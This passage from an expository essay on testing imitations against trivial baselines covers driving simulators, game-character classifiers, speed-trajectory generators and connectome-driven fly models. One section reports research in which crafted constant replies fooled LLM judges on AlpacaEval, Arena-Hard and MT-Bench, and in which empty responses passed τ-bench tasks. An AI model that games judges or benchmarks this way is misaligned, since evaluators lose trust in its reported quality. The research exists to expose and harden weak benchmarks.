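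Cherigui, Guépin and colleagues (2026), in *A Dual Perspective on Synthetic Trajectory Generators*, observe that the field has no standard evaluation method. They also distinguish preserving statistics from producing realistic individual trips. As an example, they cite work with a generator whose traces were not meant to look convincing but added up to accurate totals. Such a generator may be what a planner needs to estimate traffic volumes, but accurate totals would not show whether its routes were realistic.

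### Trivial drivers in the Waymo challenge

Montali, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge*, published scores for trivial drivers, trained models and replayed recordings together. The self-driving-car company Waymo ran the challenge to encourage better traffic simulations. Each program receives about one second of recorded traffic and simulates the next eight seconds 32 times, controlling every car, cyclist and pedestrian.

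The organisers compare the simulated results with the real ones on nine features, such as speed, distance to the nearest object and whether there was a collision. For each feature, they make a histogram of the simulated values and find the probability it assigns to the real value. The realism score is a weighted average of these probabilities, with double weight for collisions and for leaving the road. Montali and colleagues point out that a simple count of collisions would not be enough, because vehicles that never move can bring it down to zero.

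The researchers tested several trivial baselines. The random baseline, which places everything at random positions close to the self-driving car, scored 0.155 overall. The constant-velocity baseline, which keeps each vehicle or person moving at its last recorded speed and in its last recorded direction, scored 0.287. The researchers also submitted the real recordings, repeated 32 times, which scored 0.722. The best entry in the 2023 results scored 0.645.

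The scores become easier to interpret when the trivial driver counts as zero and the recordings as 100%:

rescaled score = (candidate − trivial driver) / (recordings − trivial driver).

With constant velocity as the zero point, the best entry scores (0.645 − 0.287) / (0.722 − 0.287), or 82%. The table shows the same calculation for some individual features.

| Feature | Random | Constant velocity | Best entry | Recordings | Best entry, rescaled |
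|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.002 | 0.074 | 0.445 | 0.561 | 76% |
| Angular acceleration | 0.120 | 0.035 | 0.481 | 0.489 | 98% |
| Distance to nearest object | 0.000 | 0.208 | 0.383 | 0.485 | 63% |
| Collisions | 0.000 | 0.345 | 0.893 | 1.000 | 84% |
| Time to collision | 0.734 | 0.737 | 0.832 | 0.881 | 66% |
| All nine features | 0.155 | 0.287 | 0.645 | 0.722 | 82% |

Time to collision is the time before a vehicle or person would hit another if both kept their present speeds. The random driver already scores 0.734 on this feature, so the best entry's 0.832 is less impressive than its closeness to the recordings' 0.881 suggests. After rescaling, the entry does about as well on time to collision as on distance to the nearest object, even though its raw score for distance is less than half as high. By the published weights, time to collision accounts for roughly two fifths of the random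 driver's overall score.

Of the two trivial drivers, the constant-velocity driver does much better overall than the random driver, but worse on angular acceleration because its vehicles never turn. No single fake is the worst possible on every feature, so it helps to publish several.

Raw scores can also make a weak model look respectable. Montali and colleagues tested Wayformer, a trained model that predicts movement. In one version, the model revised its plan ten times a second and the researchers submitted the same result 32 times. It scored 0.338, nearly half the recordings' score. Constant velocity with some random noise added scored 0.324. On a scale where that baseline is 0% and the recordings are 100%, Wayformer gets less than 4%. Its low score was largely due to how the researchers ran it, because it scored 0.575 when it revised its plan only twice a second.

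Adding noise improved the constant-velocity driver's score, although the noise contained no information about traffic. Without noise, all 32 simulations are identical, so they put all their probability on one course of events, and the score falls when something else happens. Some variation is reasonable because the future is uncertain, but a random number generator can supply it.

### Changes to the score

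Waymo's revisions to the scoring since the first challenge have changed the raw scores a great deal. The winning team reported 0.5168 in *Multiverse Transformer* (2023). In December 2023, according to Waymo's *Sim Agents (v0)*, Waymo improved how it detected collisions and departures from the road, and the same team's two entries then stood at 0.636 and 0.645. A newcomer scoring 0.60 under the revised rules would have appeared to beat the winner's original 0.5168, despite scoring below both of the winner's entries under the same rules.

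Waymo's *Sim Agents* describes the 2025 version, which adds a feature that measures red-light running and computes time to collision only for vehicles. *Controllable Sim Agents via Behavior Latents* (Lu, Zhu and Wang, 2026) lists three scores on this version: 0.3985 for constant velocity, 0.7855 for the trained model SMART-R1 and 0.8330 for replayed recordings. Waymo is holding no formal contest in 2026 but still accepts leaderboard entries, according to its *Challenges*.

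The constant-velocity driver's score rose from 0.287 to 0.3985 although its method had not improved. The change in scoring may therefore account for much of SMART-R1's 0.14-point lead over the best entry of 2023. SMART-R1 gets 89% on the rescaled measure, compared with 82% for the earlier entry. That suggests real but modest progress, though the two percentages summarise somewhat different sets of features and are not strictly comparable.

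Rescaling removes the effect of any change that multiplies all the scores by the same factor or adds the same amount to each. For example, *RLFTSim* (2026) compared older models under the 2025 weights, which include a red-light feature. The older models had no scores for this feature, so the paper gave them all a perfect 1. Suppose the new feature has a weight of one tenth and the other weights shrink in proportion. A fake with 0.30, a candidate with 0.65 and recordings with 0.72 would then have 0.37, 0.685 and 0.748. All three scores rise, but the candidate's rescaled score stays at 83%. However, a driver that ignores traffic lights would score below 1 on this feature, so assuming a perfect score could hide that failure.

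A program can also score high on realism without driving well. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) compares SMART-tiny, a model trained on human driving, with programs that learned by practising against copies of themselves. SMART-tiny had the highest realism score, 0.755, but it collided more often and completed fewer of its tasks. The self-taught programs scored 0.68, or 0.725 when the researchers used some human data to keep them closer to human behaviour. The score measures resemblance to recorded traffic, so a program can match human speed and acceleration more closely while driving less competently.

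### Choosing the zero and the ceiling

A rescaled score depends on which fake is assigned zero. The best 2023 entry scores 86% when the random driver is the zero point and 82% when constant velocity is. The difference can be far larger for a weak candidate. Wayformer scores 32% against the random driver, 12% against constant velocity and under 4% against constant velocity with noise. Researchers can therefore make a candidate look better by choosing a worse fake. Publishing the raw scores alongside the rescaled one lets readers choose a different zero point.

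Waymo's replayed recordings are also an imperfect upper end for the scale, because they copy the answer and so are not quite a sample of real driving. If half of all drivers at a junction turn left and half go straight, a perfect simulation will do each half the time, but a replay always does what this particular driver did. A perfect simulation would therefore probably score below the replay, and 100% may be out of reach for any program that doesn't copy the answer. Even the replay scores less than 1, because the scoring does not require events to happen at exactly the right moment, and an exact copy still produces a range of values over the eight seconds. Rescaling cannot fix the measure when a fake scores above real data, as the averaged digits did in Theis and colleagues' experiment.

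The choice of baseline matters just as much when language models stand in for survey respondents. Suppose people choose a question's five possible answers 10%, 20%, 40%, 20% and 10% of the time. A trivial respondent who picks every answer equally often chooses each one 20% of the time. Adding up the smaller of the two percentages for each answer gives an overlap of 80% between the trivial respondent and people. A language model with an overlap of 85% has therefore closed only a quarter of the gap between the trivial respondent and perfect agreement.

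Researchers may also want the model to answer as a particular group would. Suppose that among older people the shares are 15%, 25%, 35%, 15% and 10%. The uniform respondent also overlaps with this group by 80%. But a second trivial respondent, who ignores age and gives the whole population's answers, overlaps with it by 90%. A model that scored 85% would beat the uniform respondent but not the second one. It would have to exceed 90% to show that it had captured the effect of age.

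When the task is to predict individual answers, a uniform guess is right 20% of the time in the whole population, and always choosing the most popular answer is right 40% of the time. But always choosing the most popular answer gives everyone the same response, so the resulting distribution overlaps with the real one by only 40%. The best trivial strategy for predicting individual answers is therefore among the worst for matching the distribution, and a study that reports both measures needs a separate baseline for each.

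## Classifiers and language models as judges

A fixed formula such as Waymo's realism score measures only the features its designers chose. A trained classifier can find others, because training adjusts its parameters so that its answers match the labels on real and imitated examples as often as possible. Researchers then test the classifier on new samples and use its accuracy as the similarity score. As with human judges, chance is 50% if half the samples are real.

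If a classifier's accuracy is well above 50% on enough new samples, the two sources differ somewhere in the data. Accuracy near 50% doesn't show that they are the same, because the classifier or its training may be too limited to detect a difference.

The new samples should also come from new people. A classifier trained on four players may learn their habits and do well on their other recordings without learning anything that distinguishes people in general from programs.

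### The Navigation Turing Test

Devlin and colleagues wanted an automatic substitute for human judges of game characters, because developers cannot ask people to assess every new version. In their task, a character starts on an island and crosses a large map to a target in one of 16 places. Seven people recorded 140 of these journeys.

The researchers compared them with two agents that had learned the task by trial and error, with rewards for approaching and reaching the target. The "symbolic" agent received a few numbers, including its own position and the direction and distance of the target. The "hybrid" agent also received a coarse image showing how far away its surroundings were. The researchers expected the hybrid to move more like a person because its information was closer to a player's.

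Sixty people, in two groups of 30, each watched ten pairs of videos and chose the one more likely to show a human player. In six of the pairs, one video showed a person and the other an agent. The first group picked the person over the hybrid agent 84% of the time, and the second picked the person over the symbolic agent 77% of the time, so both agents failed. In the other four pairs, one video showed the hybrid agent and the other the symbolic agent. The first group chose the hybrid as more human-like 78% of the time, and the second group 62%.

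These results conflict on which agent is more human-like. The hybrid won the direct comparisons, but judges found it slightly easier to tell from a person (p = 0.046). Each detection rate comes from a different group watching only six pairs, so the particular videos may explain the difference. Devlin and colleagues suggest that judgements of human-likeness may depend on what else the judge has seen.

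They then trained six classifiers to tell people from agents. The classifiers differed in their input and in whether they processed single moments, sequences or a whole journey at once. The table gives the average over five training runs.

| What the classifier received | Identified the person | Agreed with most judges about which agent was more human-like |
|---|---|---|
| Positions, one moment at a time | 85% | 47.5% |
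| Positions, in sequence | 85% | 40% |
| Video frames, one at a time | 63% | 22.5% |
| Video frames, in sequence | 77% | 42.5% |
| The path drawn from above | 58% | 52.5% |
| The video condensed into one image | 72% | 47.5% |

The two classifiers that used positions did about as well as the human judges. But the first column of results comes from only 12 pairs of videos, so 85% is about ten right and 58% is seven. Someone guessing would get at least ten right about 2% of the time and at least seven right 39% of the time. The classifier that saw the path from above may therefore have learned nothing useful, although people easily detected the same agents.

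The classifiers that used positions did worse than the others during development, when the test recordings came from the same four players as the training recordings, but they did best on recordings from three new players. Devlin and colleagues think the classifiers that used video had overfitted, meaning they had learned details peculiar to their training examples.

### Accuracy and agreement with people

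In every pair of videos showing a person and an agent, most judges chose the person. A classifier's agreement with the majority on these pairs was therefore equal to its accuracy, so agreement adds no evidence that the classifier classifies behaviour as people do.

The pairs of agents provide a better test because neither video shows a person. On these pairs, the classifiers agreed with the majority of human judges between 22.5% and 52.5% of the time, no better than guessing. Even when a video showed a person, the classifiers were not reliably most confident about the pairs on which the human judges agreed most. The highest rank correlation between classifier confidence and human agreement was 0.36, where 1 would mean identical orderings.

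One possible reason for this gap is that the classifiers learned from labels giving each recording's true origin, not from people's impressions. They could use any feature that separated people from agents, including one that no viewer would notice. For example, the agents could turn only by fixed angles of 30, 45 or 90 degrees, while the people steered with a keyboard and mouse. A classifier that relied on this difference would reject both agents equally firmly, so its scores would not show which one looked more human. The accuracy figures do not show which features the classifiers used.

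The human majority is also an imperfect standard. There were only eight pairs of agents, and judges often disagreed about them, so a single judge would not always have matched the majority either. The results still don't support using these classifiers to decide which of two agents is more human-like, which a developer comparing successive versions would need to know. Devlin and colleagues call that problem unsolved. They also advise against rewarding agents for satisfying such a classifier, because agents can learn to exploit its weaknesses.

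They did not enter a trivial fake. The human judges identified both agents, so there was little need to test them with one, but it would have been a useful test of the classifiers. The classifiers were trained only to distinguish people from two skilled agents, and a character that wandered at random would have differed from people in other ways. A classifier might have labelled it human because it lacked those agents' traits, much as GPTZero often failed to identify ELIZA as a machine.

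### A statistical test on the same recordings

Colbert and Saeedi (2022), in *Human-Like Navigation Behavior*, used a statistical test instead of a trained classifier. They took many short stretches of movement from each journey, 4 to 32 time steps long, and shifted them to the same starting point. They then compared people's stretches with an agent's using the maximum mean discrepancy, a measure of distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical.

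Random samples differ somewhat even when they come from the same source, so the researchers needed to know how much distance to expect by chance. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Repeatedly draw one sample from the people and one from the agent, and record the distance between them.
2. Find the value that a tenth of these distances fall below.
3. Mix all the movements together, repeatedly draw two samples from the mixture, and count how often the distance between them exceeds that value.

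If the people and the agent move alike, mixing them changes nothing, and about 90% of the distances in the third step exceed the value. If they move differently, the distances between them are larger than those within the mixture, and the percentage falls towards zero. Colbert and Saeedi use this percentage as their similarity score.

They applied the test to recordings from Devlin and colleagues and to their own maze game, in which players collect tokens. The table gives the range of scores across four stretch lengths.

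| Game | Comparison | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation Turing Test | People and people | 89–91% |
| Navigation Turing Test | People and the hybrid agent | 20–21% |
| Navigation Turing Test | People and the symbolic agent | 8–9% |
| Maze | One player and another | 69–79% |
| Maze | Both players and a trained agent | 74–78% |
| Maze | Both players and a scripted agent | 0% |

The comparisons between people are positive controls, but they check different things. For the Navigation Turing Test, the researchers split the pooled human journeys at random, so the same players could appear in both halves. The score near 90% confirms that the procedure works when there is no real difference between the groups. In the maze, they compared two individuals, who scored well below 90% because they moved differently. The trained agent resembled the two players about as closely as they resembled each other,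 so a score of 75% is no reason to conclude that it isn't a person.

The scripted agent is the closest to a trivial fake in either study. It knew where every token was and always went to the nearest one, using a built-in map of the walkable areas. It scored zero in every setting, which shows that the test can reject a simple imitation. However, it may have been easy to catch, because it hit walls only 0.16 times per section of maze, compared with 0.46 and 0.75 for the two people.

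A fake that joined short stretches of recorded human movement in random order would be harder to detect. The test covers at most 32 steps at a time, while the longest journeys in the maze took thousands, so this fake could match people closely without heading for any destination. It would resemble the hide-and-seek program that followed human paths between randomly chosen tiles.

Colbert and Saeedi report that their test agrees with human judgement because it ranks the hybrid agent above the symbolic one. With only two agents, a random ranking would agree half the time. They also cite the first group's 78% preference for the hybrid but not the second group's 62%. The detection rates favoured the symbolic agent.

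The scores should not be read as percentages of shared behaviour either. In a demonstration with artificial data, the averages of two sources differed by a tenth of a standard deviation on each of 128 features. The score was 1.1%, although the best possible judge of a single sample would be right only 71% of the time. The score also depends on the cut-off in the second step. With the median as the cut-off instead of the lowest tenth, the hybrid's score fell from about 20% to under 2%, and the score for people against people fell to about 50%. Like Waymo's realism scores, the scores mean little without a score for real behaviour under the same settings.

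### One judge for six generators

In *Physics-Informed Diffusion Models for Vehicle Speed Trajectory Generation*, Sokolov, Behnia and Karbowski (2026) used the same kind of classifier to judge six generators. The real data were 6,367 GPS records from around Chicago, each tracking a vehicle's speed from one stop to the next. The classifier was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, and a score of 0.5 again means chance performance.

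Two of the generators, CSDI and U-Net, are diffusion models, which learn to turn random noise into realistic data. The Markov chain chooses each speed based on the previous two. The other three are general-purpose programs for generating or forecasting data. The table also shows how far each generator's speeds were from the real distribution, where zero is a perfect match. It also shows how large a predictor's errors were on real trips after it was trained on each generator's output.

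| Generator | Judge's score | Distance from real speeds | Prediction error, km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSDI | 0.49 | 0.30 | 2.1 |
| U-Net | 0.62 | 0.56 | 4.2 |
| Markov chain | 0.85 | 1.82 | 8.5 |
| Chronos | 0.78 | 2.15 | 5.4 |
| DoppelGANger | 0.51 | 3.42 | 12.3 |
| SDV | 0.99 | 2.87 | 15.2 |

The researchers used the Markov chain as a baseline but did not test a trivial fake. The chain's score of 0.85 makes CSDI's 0.49 more informative, because the judge could evidently detect a simpler imitation. SDV, whose output contained sudden jumps, was even easier to detect.

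DoppelGANger's random forest score of 0.51, almost the same as CSDI's, is much harder to explain. Sokolov and colleagues report that 87% of DoppelGANger's records looked like motorway driving, compared with only 16% of the real records, and that its speeds were further from the real ones than any other generator's. A judge who called every motorway record artificial and every other record real would be right about 87% of DoppelGANger's records and 84% of the real ones, or roughly 85% on average.

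The researchers describe this as good indistinguishability despite other problems. But if the other figures are right, the forest missed a difference that a single rule would have detected. It may have lacked the features that define motorway driving, or there may have been an error in its training or reported score. CSDI's good result therefore needs support from the other measures, and they do support it. DoppelGANger's records were also a poor basis for predicting real trips, so the prediction test identified a bad generator that the classifier had missed.

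### Constant answers before language-model judges

Researchers also use language models as judges, usually to decide which of two answers is better rather than which came from a person. A program that gives the same reply to every question is a trivial fake for such a test. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) entered such programs in three popular benchmarks judged by a version of GPT-4.

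In AlpacaEval 2.0, a judge compares a program's answers to 805 instructions with those of a reference model. Giving the same reply to every instruction won less than 1% of comparisons when that reply contained only self-praise or a request to be chosen. The researchers then designed a constant reply to mislead the judge. It addressed none of the instructions, but it matched or beat the best verified entries of the time.

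| Benchmark | Constant text | Best verified entry before October 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate adjusted for length | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

The adjustment is meant to stop long answers from gaining an unfair advantage, but it raised this short text's win rate on AlpacaEval, which was 76.9% without it.

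The judge can recognise an ordinary constant reply as irrelevant, but a constant reply designed to deceive it can get a high score without answering the question. Rejecting trivial fakes therefore gives a benchmark little protection against entrants who optimise for the judge, and public rankings give them a reason to do so.

Agreeing with people on ordinary answers doesn't protect a judge from being fooled either. Zheng and colleagues found that Meta's Llama-3-70B agreed with the majority of human annotators 68.8% of the time, slightly more often than an individual annotator did (65.7%). Yet it gave a 95.1% win rate to the same text given as the answer to every question.

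They also tried two simple defences. The first was to keep the exact wording of the judge's instructions secret and publish only paraphrases. This did not help, because a text designed with the paraphrases still won about 92% of comparisons judged by a smaller Llama model. The second was a filter that rejects improbable-looking text, which also failed to catch the designed replies reliably.

Later researchers have tried to make the judges more robust. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, when asked to judge whether answers were correct, wrongly accepted replies containing only punctuation up to 35% of the time, while judges retrained to resist near-empty replies accepted almost none. Retraining therefore helped against one kind of fake, but this does not establish that the retrained judges would resist others.

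*LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) tested 15 attacks and 8 defences on 13 models, and found that a judge's resistance to attack depends heavily on both the model and the wording of its instructions. Researchers who change either should therefore test its resistance again. A judge that rejects fakes may still not be useful, so *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (2026) proposes separate tests for rejecting fakes and for usefulness. In one of its studies, the judging passed every check involving clones but missed both strict standards for usefulness.

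The same check applies to benchmarks that score an agent's success instead of its likeness to a person. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, report that an agent returning only empty responses passed 38% of the airline tasks in τ-bench, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. The empty responses passed because the benchmark counted doing nothing as success when a request was impossible to fulfil. *Do Agent Benchmarks Do What They Say?* (2026) cites this case in a survey of recent audits, some of which check whether a benchmark's verdicts match what the agents achieved.

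### Judges that are too weak or too strong

DoppelGANger's near-perfect score is an example of a weak judge passing a bad imitation. A strong judge can instead reject a good imitation because of an irrelevant detail, such as a fault in the recordings.

Devlin and colleagues found such a trace in their own videos. Human players had to end each recording by hand, so their characters stood still briefly at the end. A classifier could have used this pause to identify every human video without learning anything about how people navigate, and it would have rejected even a perfect imitation of human movement. The researchers therefore cut the last one to three seconds from the human videos. They also masked a label showing the computer's name. Such editing removes only the traces that researchers notice, and a classifier may still use others.

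Differences between people's and agents' controls may also have lowered the agents' scores. In the Navigation Turing Test, where people could steer more freely than the agents, neither agent scored above 21% on Colbert and Saeedi's test. In the maze, where people and programs had the same set of moves, the trained agent scored about as well as a person. The games and agents differed in other ways too, so we can't conclude from this comparison that the controls caused the low scores. Researchers could test this by giving people and agents the same controls in both games.

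A judge can also be too sensitive to small but real differences. An earlier version of Colbert and Saeedi's statistical test almost always gave a score of zero, which they say made it useless for comparing imitations. They made the new test less sensitive so that it could rank imitations. But a less sensitive test lets more fakes through, so researchers should test the trivial fake again after each adjustment.

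Two positive controls can show whether a judge rejects candidates for the wrong reasons. One is to train the same kind of classifier to separate two groups of real people. If it reaches 65% accuracy, a candidate that such a classifier detects 65% of the time may be no more unusual than another person. The other is to replay recorded human movements through the software that runs and records the imitation. If a classifier can tell these replays from the original recordings, it is detecting the software or the recording process, because the movements are the same.

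Whether a trace matters depends on what the imitation is for. The Markov chain's speed records were jerky, partly because it rounds speeds into steps of half a metre per second. Its accelerations varied about four times as much as real ones, which may be how the random forest recognised it. This matters for estimating fuel use, because acceleration takes energy. Someone who needs only each trip's average speed could reasonably ignore it, and a judge that rejected the Markov chain for its jerkiness would be too strict for that purpose.

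## Fakes that behave correctly but work differently

The fakes in the earlier studies lacked something that good behaviour requires, such as a destination or a link between question and answer. But some researchers adopt the most ambitious reading of a pass and take it as evidence that the candidate works in the same way as the real agent. Testing that inference requires a different kind of fake, which can behave perfectly well as long as its makers know it works differently from the real agent.

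A group at the University of Washington built such a fake in 2026 by connecting a simulated worm's nervous system to a simulated fly's body, which then walked like a fly. The group was responding to a company's claim to have uploaded a fly's brain to a computer.

### The uploaded fly

The company Eon Systems announced on 8 March 2026 that it had used the connectome of a fruit fly's brain, a map of its neurons and their connections, to control a simulated body. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, called the result "a real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He attributed its success to the pattern and strength of the connections, to a record of which neurons excite or inhibit others, and to a simple model of how neurons fire. He did not explain how Eon had calculated the 91%. He also gave no score for a fly with a scrambled brain, so the figure lacks a baseline like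 the one that made Waymo's realism scores interpretable.

Two days later, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gave a more modest account. The brain model has about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. In the company's video, the fly follows taste cues towards food, stops to clean off virtual dust, and then eats. Every 15 milliseconds, the software sends sensory signals to the brain model, reads the activity of a few neurons that carry commands to the body, and converts it into instructions such as turning or walking faster. Separate controllers, trained to walk by imitating real flies, then move the legs. Eon's staff chose by hand how strongly each neuron affects the body. They also connected a model of the visual system, but call its signals somewhat "decorative" because they hardly influence what the fly does.

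The realistic leg movements are therefore poor evidence about the brain's wiring. The wiring could determine when the fly turns, grooms or eats, but a few simple rules might produce the same video: turn towards the sweeter side, clean off dust when it builds up, and eat on reaching food. Eon describes no comparison with such rules or with a scrambled connectome. It acknowledges that its results do not prove structure alone can reproduce everything a fly does.

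The brain model that Eon started from has better evidence behind it. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) notes that this model predicted which neurons drive feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions. Because those predictions are about particular neurons, they test the mechanism more directly than a video of a walking fly can.

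### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

Brunton, Abe and colleagues (2026), in *The digital sphinx*, used the connectome of the nematode worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They based the strength of each connection on its number of synapses, the contact points between two neurons, and made it excitatory or inhibitory depending on the sending neuron's chemical messenger. They did not train these connections. Their fly body had 42 actuators to move its six legs and 148 sensors for the angles of its legs and body and how those angles were changing.

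The worm's nervous system and the fly's body worked together in a loop:

1. The software sent the sensor readings to the worm's 82 sensory neurons by random projection, which gives each neuron a random mixture of the readings. It took no account of whether a neuron normally responds to touch, chemicals or something else.
2. The signals spread through the worm's fixed connections to its motor neurons.
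3. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the motor neurons into forces on the fly's legs.
4. A physics simulator calculated how the body moved, which produced new sensor readings.

Only the artificial network in the third step learned anything. The researchers trained it by deep reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error, to reproduce the recorded joint movements of real flies.

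The sphinx reproduced the movements of individual joints and the coordination between legs. Brunton and colleagues call its walking "highly realistic" and support this with a video and examples of its joint movements alongside those of real flies. They did not ask judges to tell the sphinx from a real fly, and they give no overall measure of error, so it is not clear how close the match is.

They nevertheless consider the model scientifically meaningless. Worms have no legs and move by wriggling, and a fly needs more motor neurons for its legs than the worm has in its whole body. They think the worm's connectome only supplies activity varied enough for the trained network to use. They say a randomly connected network could do this just as well, as in reservoir computing, where signals pass through a fixed network and training adjusts only the part that reads the result.

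### The argument from a wrong mechanism

The case against inferring mechanism from behaviour has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A test that establishes a model's mechanism must reject a system with the wrong mechanism.
2. The sphinx has the wrong mechanism for a fly.
3. The sphinx walks like a fly, so a test that compares only walking would accept it.
4. Therefore, matching a fly's walking does not establish that a model works like a fly.

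The conclusion follows from the premises, and one counterexample is enough because the claim is only that behaviour doesn't guarantee mechanism. Neuroscientists had made this point before, but the sphinx adds a working example that anyone can watch. In *OpenWorm*, Szigeti, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) describe a project to simulate *C. elegans* and say that behaving identically to the worm is "necessary, but not sufficient" for their purpose. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) say that using behaviour to estimate how neurons interact is essentially impossible, since many different neuronal properties can produce the same behaviour.

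Researchers seldom need a guarantee, however. They also want to know how much a match should raise their confidence in a model, which depends on how often wrong models match too:

odds after a match = odds before × P(match if the mechanism is right) / P(match if it is wrong).

Suppose training produces realistic walking 95% of the time with a fly's wiring and 90% of the time with the wrong wiring. The ratio of these success rates is 1.06, so realistic walking is almost no evidence that the wiring is right. If the wrong wiring succeeded only 5% of the time, the ratio would be 19 and realistic walking would be strong evidence. The sphinx shows that one wrong connectome can succeed. Researchers would have to try many wrong connectomes to estimate how often this happens.

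The third premise also depends on what the test measures. Szigeti and colleagues describe a stricter test that the computer scientist David Harel proposed for a simulated worm. An expert chooses the experimental conditions and the measurements, receives unlabelled data from the real worm and the simulation, and tries to identify the simulation. An expert who could ask for the activity of particular neurons would quickly reject the sphinx as a model of a fly. The argument therefore applies to tests of outward behaviour, but may not apply to tests that also measure the agent's internal workings. Some definitions of emulation already require internal similarity. The Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes research on brain emulation, uses the word only for systems that reproduce another system's behaviour by recreating its internal dynamics.

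In The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*, Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, agrees that the company's fly is "not a full blown copy of a fly" and suggests calling it a digital twin or an embodied model. He adds that the company partly wanted to show that such work is no longer science fiction. He answers the complaint about the word "uploaded", but not the question of whether a random network would have done as well. Srinivas Turaga, a neuroscientist who took no part in either project, told the magazine that a random network might have.

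The Transmitter reports that Eon used deep reinforcement learning to join its components, but Eon says the links were set by hand and the controllers were trained by imitation. On either account, a trained component produces the steps. But if Eon's account is right, its fly and the sphinx are less alike than the magazine implies. The sphinx's trained network had to turn the activity of a whole set of motor neurons into leg movements, while Eon's controllers needed only a few commands.

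### The reviewers' objections

eLife published the sphinx paper on 17 August 2026 with an editorial assessment and three reviews, and lists this version as not yet revised in response. The editors judged the evidence for the basic claim solid but asked for more analysis and a better description of the methods.

*The digital sphinx* claims that a random network would work as well as the worm's connectome, but doesn't test one. One reviewer asked for the connectome to be replaced with a random network, a shuffled version of the connectome or some other simple system. The claim is plausible, since the trained network does all the learning, but it needs testing. The paper's main argument doesn't depend on it, because the worm's wiring would still be the wrong wiring for a fly even if it worked better than random wiring.

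Two reviewers point out that worms also move rhythmically. Training might have found a genuine rhythm in the worm's circuits and converted it into steps, in which case the model would be a poor copy of a fly but not meaningless. The second premise would then need qualifying, because the sphinx and the fly would share a general mechanism, a rhythm generator, despite their different wiring. Brunton and colleagues instead say that the worm's neurons were active in cycles because the moving legs sent them cyclic signals. The researchers could test this by cutting off those signals and seeing whether the neurons continued to oscillate.

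The reviewers also question the task, since imitating a stretch of walking may not be very complex. One of them suspects that the worm's connectome would do less well at visual navigation. Cenkner and colleagues likewise require that the task in their hide-and-seek test be rich enough for a simple program to fail.

Some recent demonstrations with fly connectomes do not meet that condition. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault, 2026) discusses a simulated fly that appears to play a virtual-reality game in which players slice blocks in time to music. The fly's creator said it was overtrained on a single track, could not play others and made little use of what it saw. Mineault writes that "the connectome is beside the point" in other projects that add a flexible trained program to a connectome.

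One reviewer asks how the authors could have discovered that their model was useless if they had not known from the start. If they had used a fly's connectome and connected its sensory neurons correctly, the walking might have looked the same, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to doubt the model.

### Rewired flies

One way to answer that question is to scramble the wiring and see which results still hold. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, did this with two connectomes of the fly's nerve cord, which is comparable to the spinal cord. They simulated the leg circuits, about 10,000 neurons in each connectome, without training any connections or adding a trained network to interpret the output. They then made 30 rewired versions of each, in six families of five. Some versions kept little more than the number of connections, while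 the strictest also kept the number of connections between groups of neurons defined by location and developmental origin.

The researchers measured how rhythmic the activity was and how well opposing muscles alternated. A leg joint has extensor muscles, which straighten it, and flexor muscles, which bend it. For each of 20 extensor-flexor pairs, they correlated the activity of the neurons driving the two muscle groups, then reversed the sign. The coordination score is the average of these values, with a pair counting as zero if the activity on either side hardly varied. It reaches 1 when all pairs alternate perfectly and falls below zero when opposing muscles tend to contract together.

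Coordination distinguished the real wiring from the fakes, but rhythm did not. In one connectome, 9 of the 30 rewired versions were at least as rhythmic as the original, and in the second, 14 were. For coordination, the real network scored 0.31 in the first connectome, where no rewired version scored above 0.14, and 0.17 in the second, where none scored above 0.08. The comparison was fair in one important respect, because the researchers searched the same 132 settings for every network and used the one that gave it the best coordination.

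They also found a likely reason for the difference. In the real wiring, neurons that excite one muscle group tend to inhibit the opposing group through an intermediate inhibitory neuron. When the researchers moved about 27% of the input between opposing groups in one connectome, while hardly changing how much input each motor neuron received, the score fell from 0.31 to −0.08. Moving inputs within the same group preserved almost 90% of the score. Coordination also disappeared in the other connectome, but that experiment missed some of the criteria they had set in advance.

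These results support only a modest claim about mechanism, because the model has no body and scores of 0.31 and 0.17 are far from perfect alternation. Each family also had only five networks, so a real connectome that was no better than the strictest fakes would still come first by chance one time in six. Both real connectomes came first, with about twice the score of the best fake, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

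How the wiring is scrambled also matters. *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison* (2026) describes an experiment in which random wiring evolved to perform better than a simplified fly connectome because randomising the connections had created shortcuts between sensory and motor neurons. A shuffled worm might outperform the sphinx for the same reason, and the result would then reflect the shortcuts rather than the value of the worm's wiring.

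A very crude scramble can make the real wiring look more special than it is. *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly* (2026) compares a trained controller based on a fly connectome with one based on a random network of the same size. Sensory, central and motor neurons behaved differently from one another in the connectome but almost identically in the random network. The paper attributes this to the biological wiring. But a random network also lacks general features of the connectome, such as a few neurons with very many connections, and any of these might explain the difference. Guan and colleagues cite work in which the apparent advantages of a connectome largely disappeared when each neuron in the random networks had as many connections as it did in the connectome.

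Beating a good set of rewired networks is not conclusive either. According to *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* (2026), the outcome can also depend on how researchers choose a model's settings, on unmeasured properties of the neurons and on the training procedure.

### Predicting brain activity without understanding language

Researchers have also inferred shared mechanisms from brain recordings. They give a language model the same text that a person reads in a scanner, then use the model's internal activity to predict the person's brain activity. The accuracy of the predictions on new text is the model's brain score. One version is

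brain score = 1 − (squared error of the model's predictions / squared error of always predicting the average).

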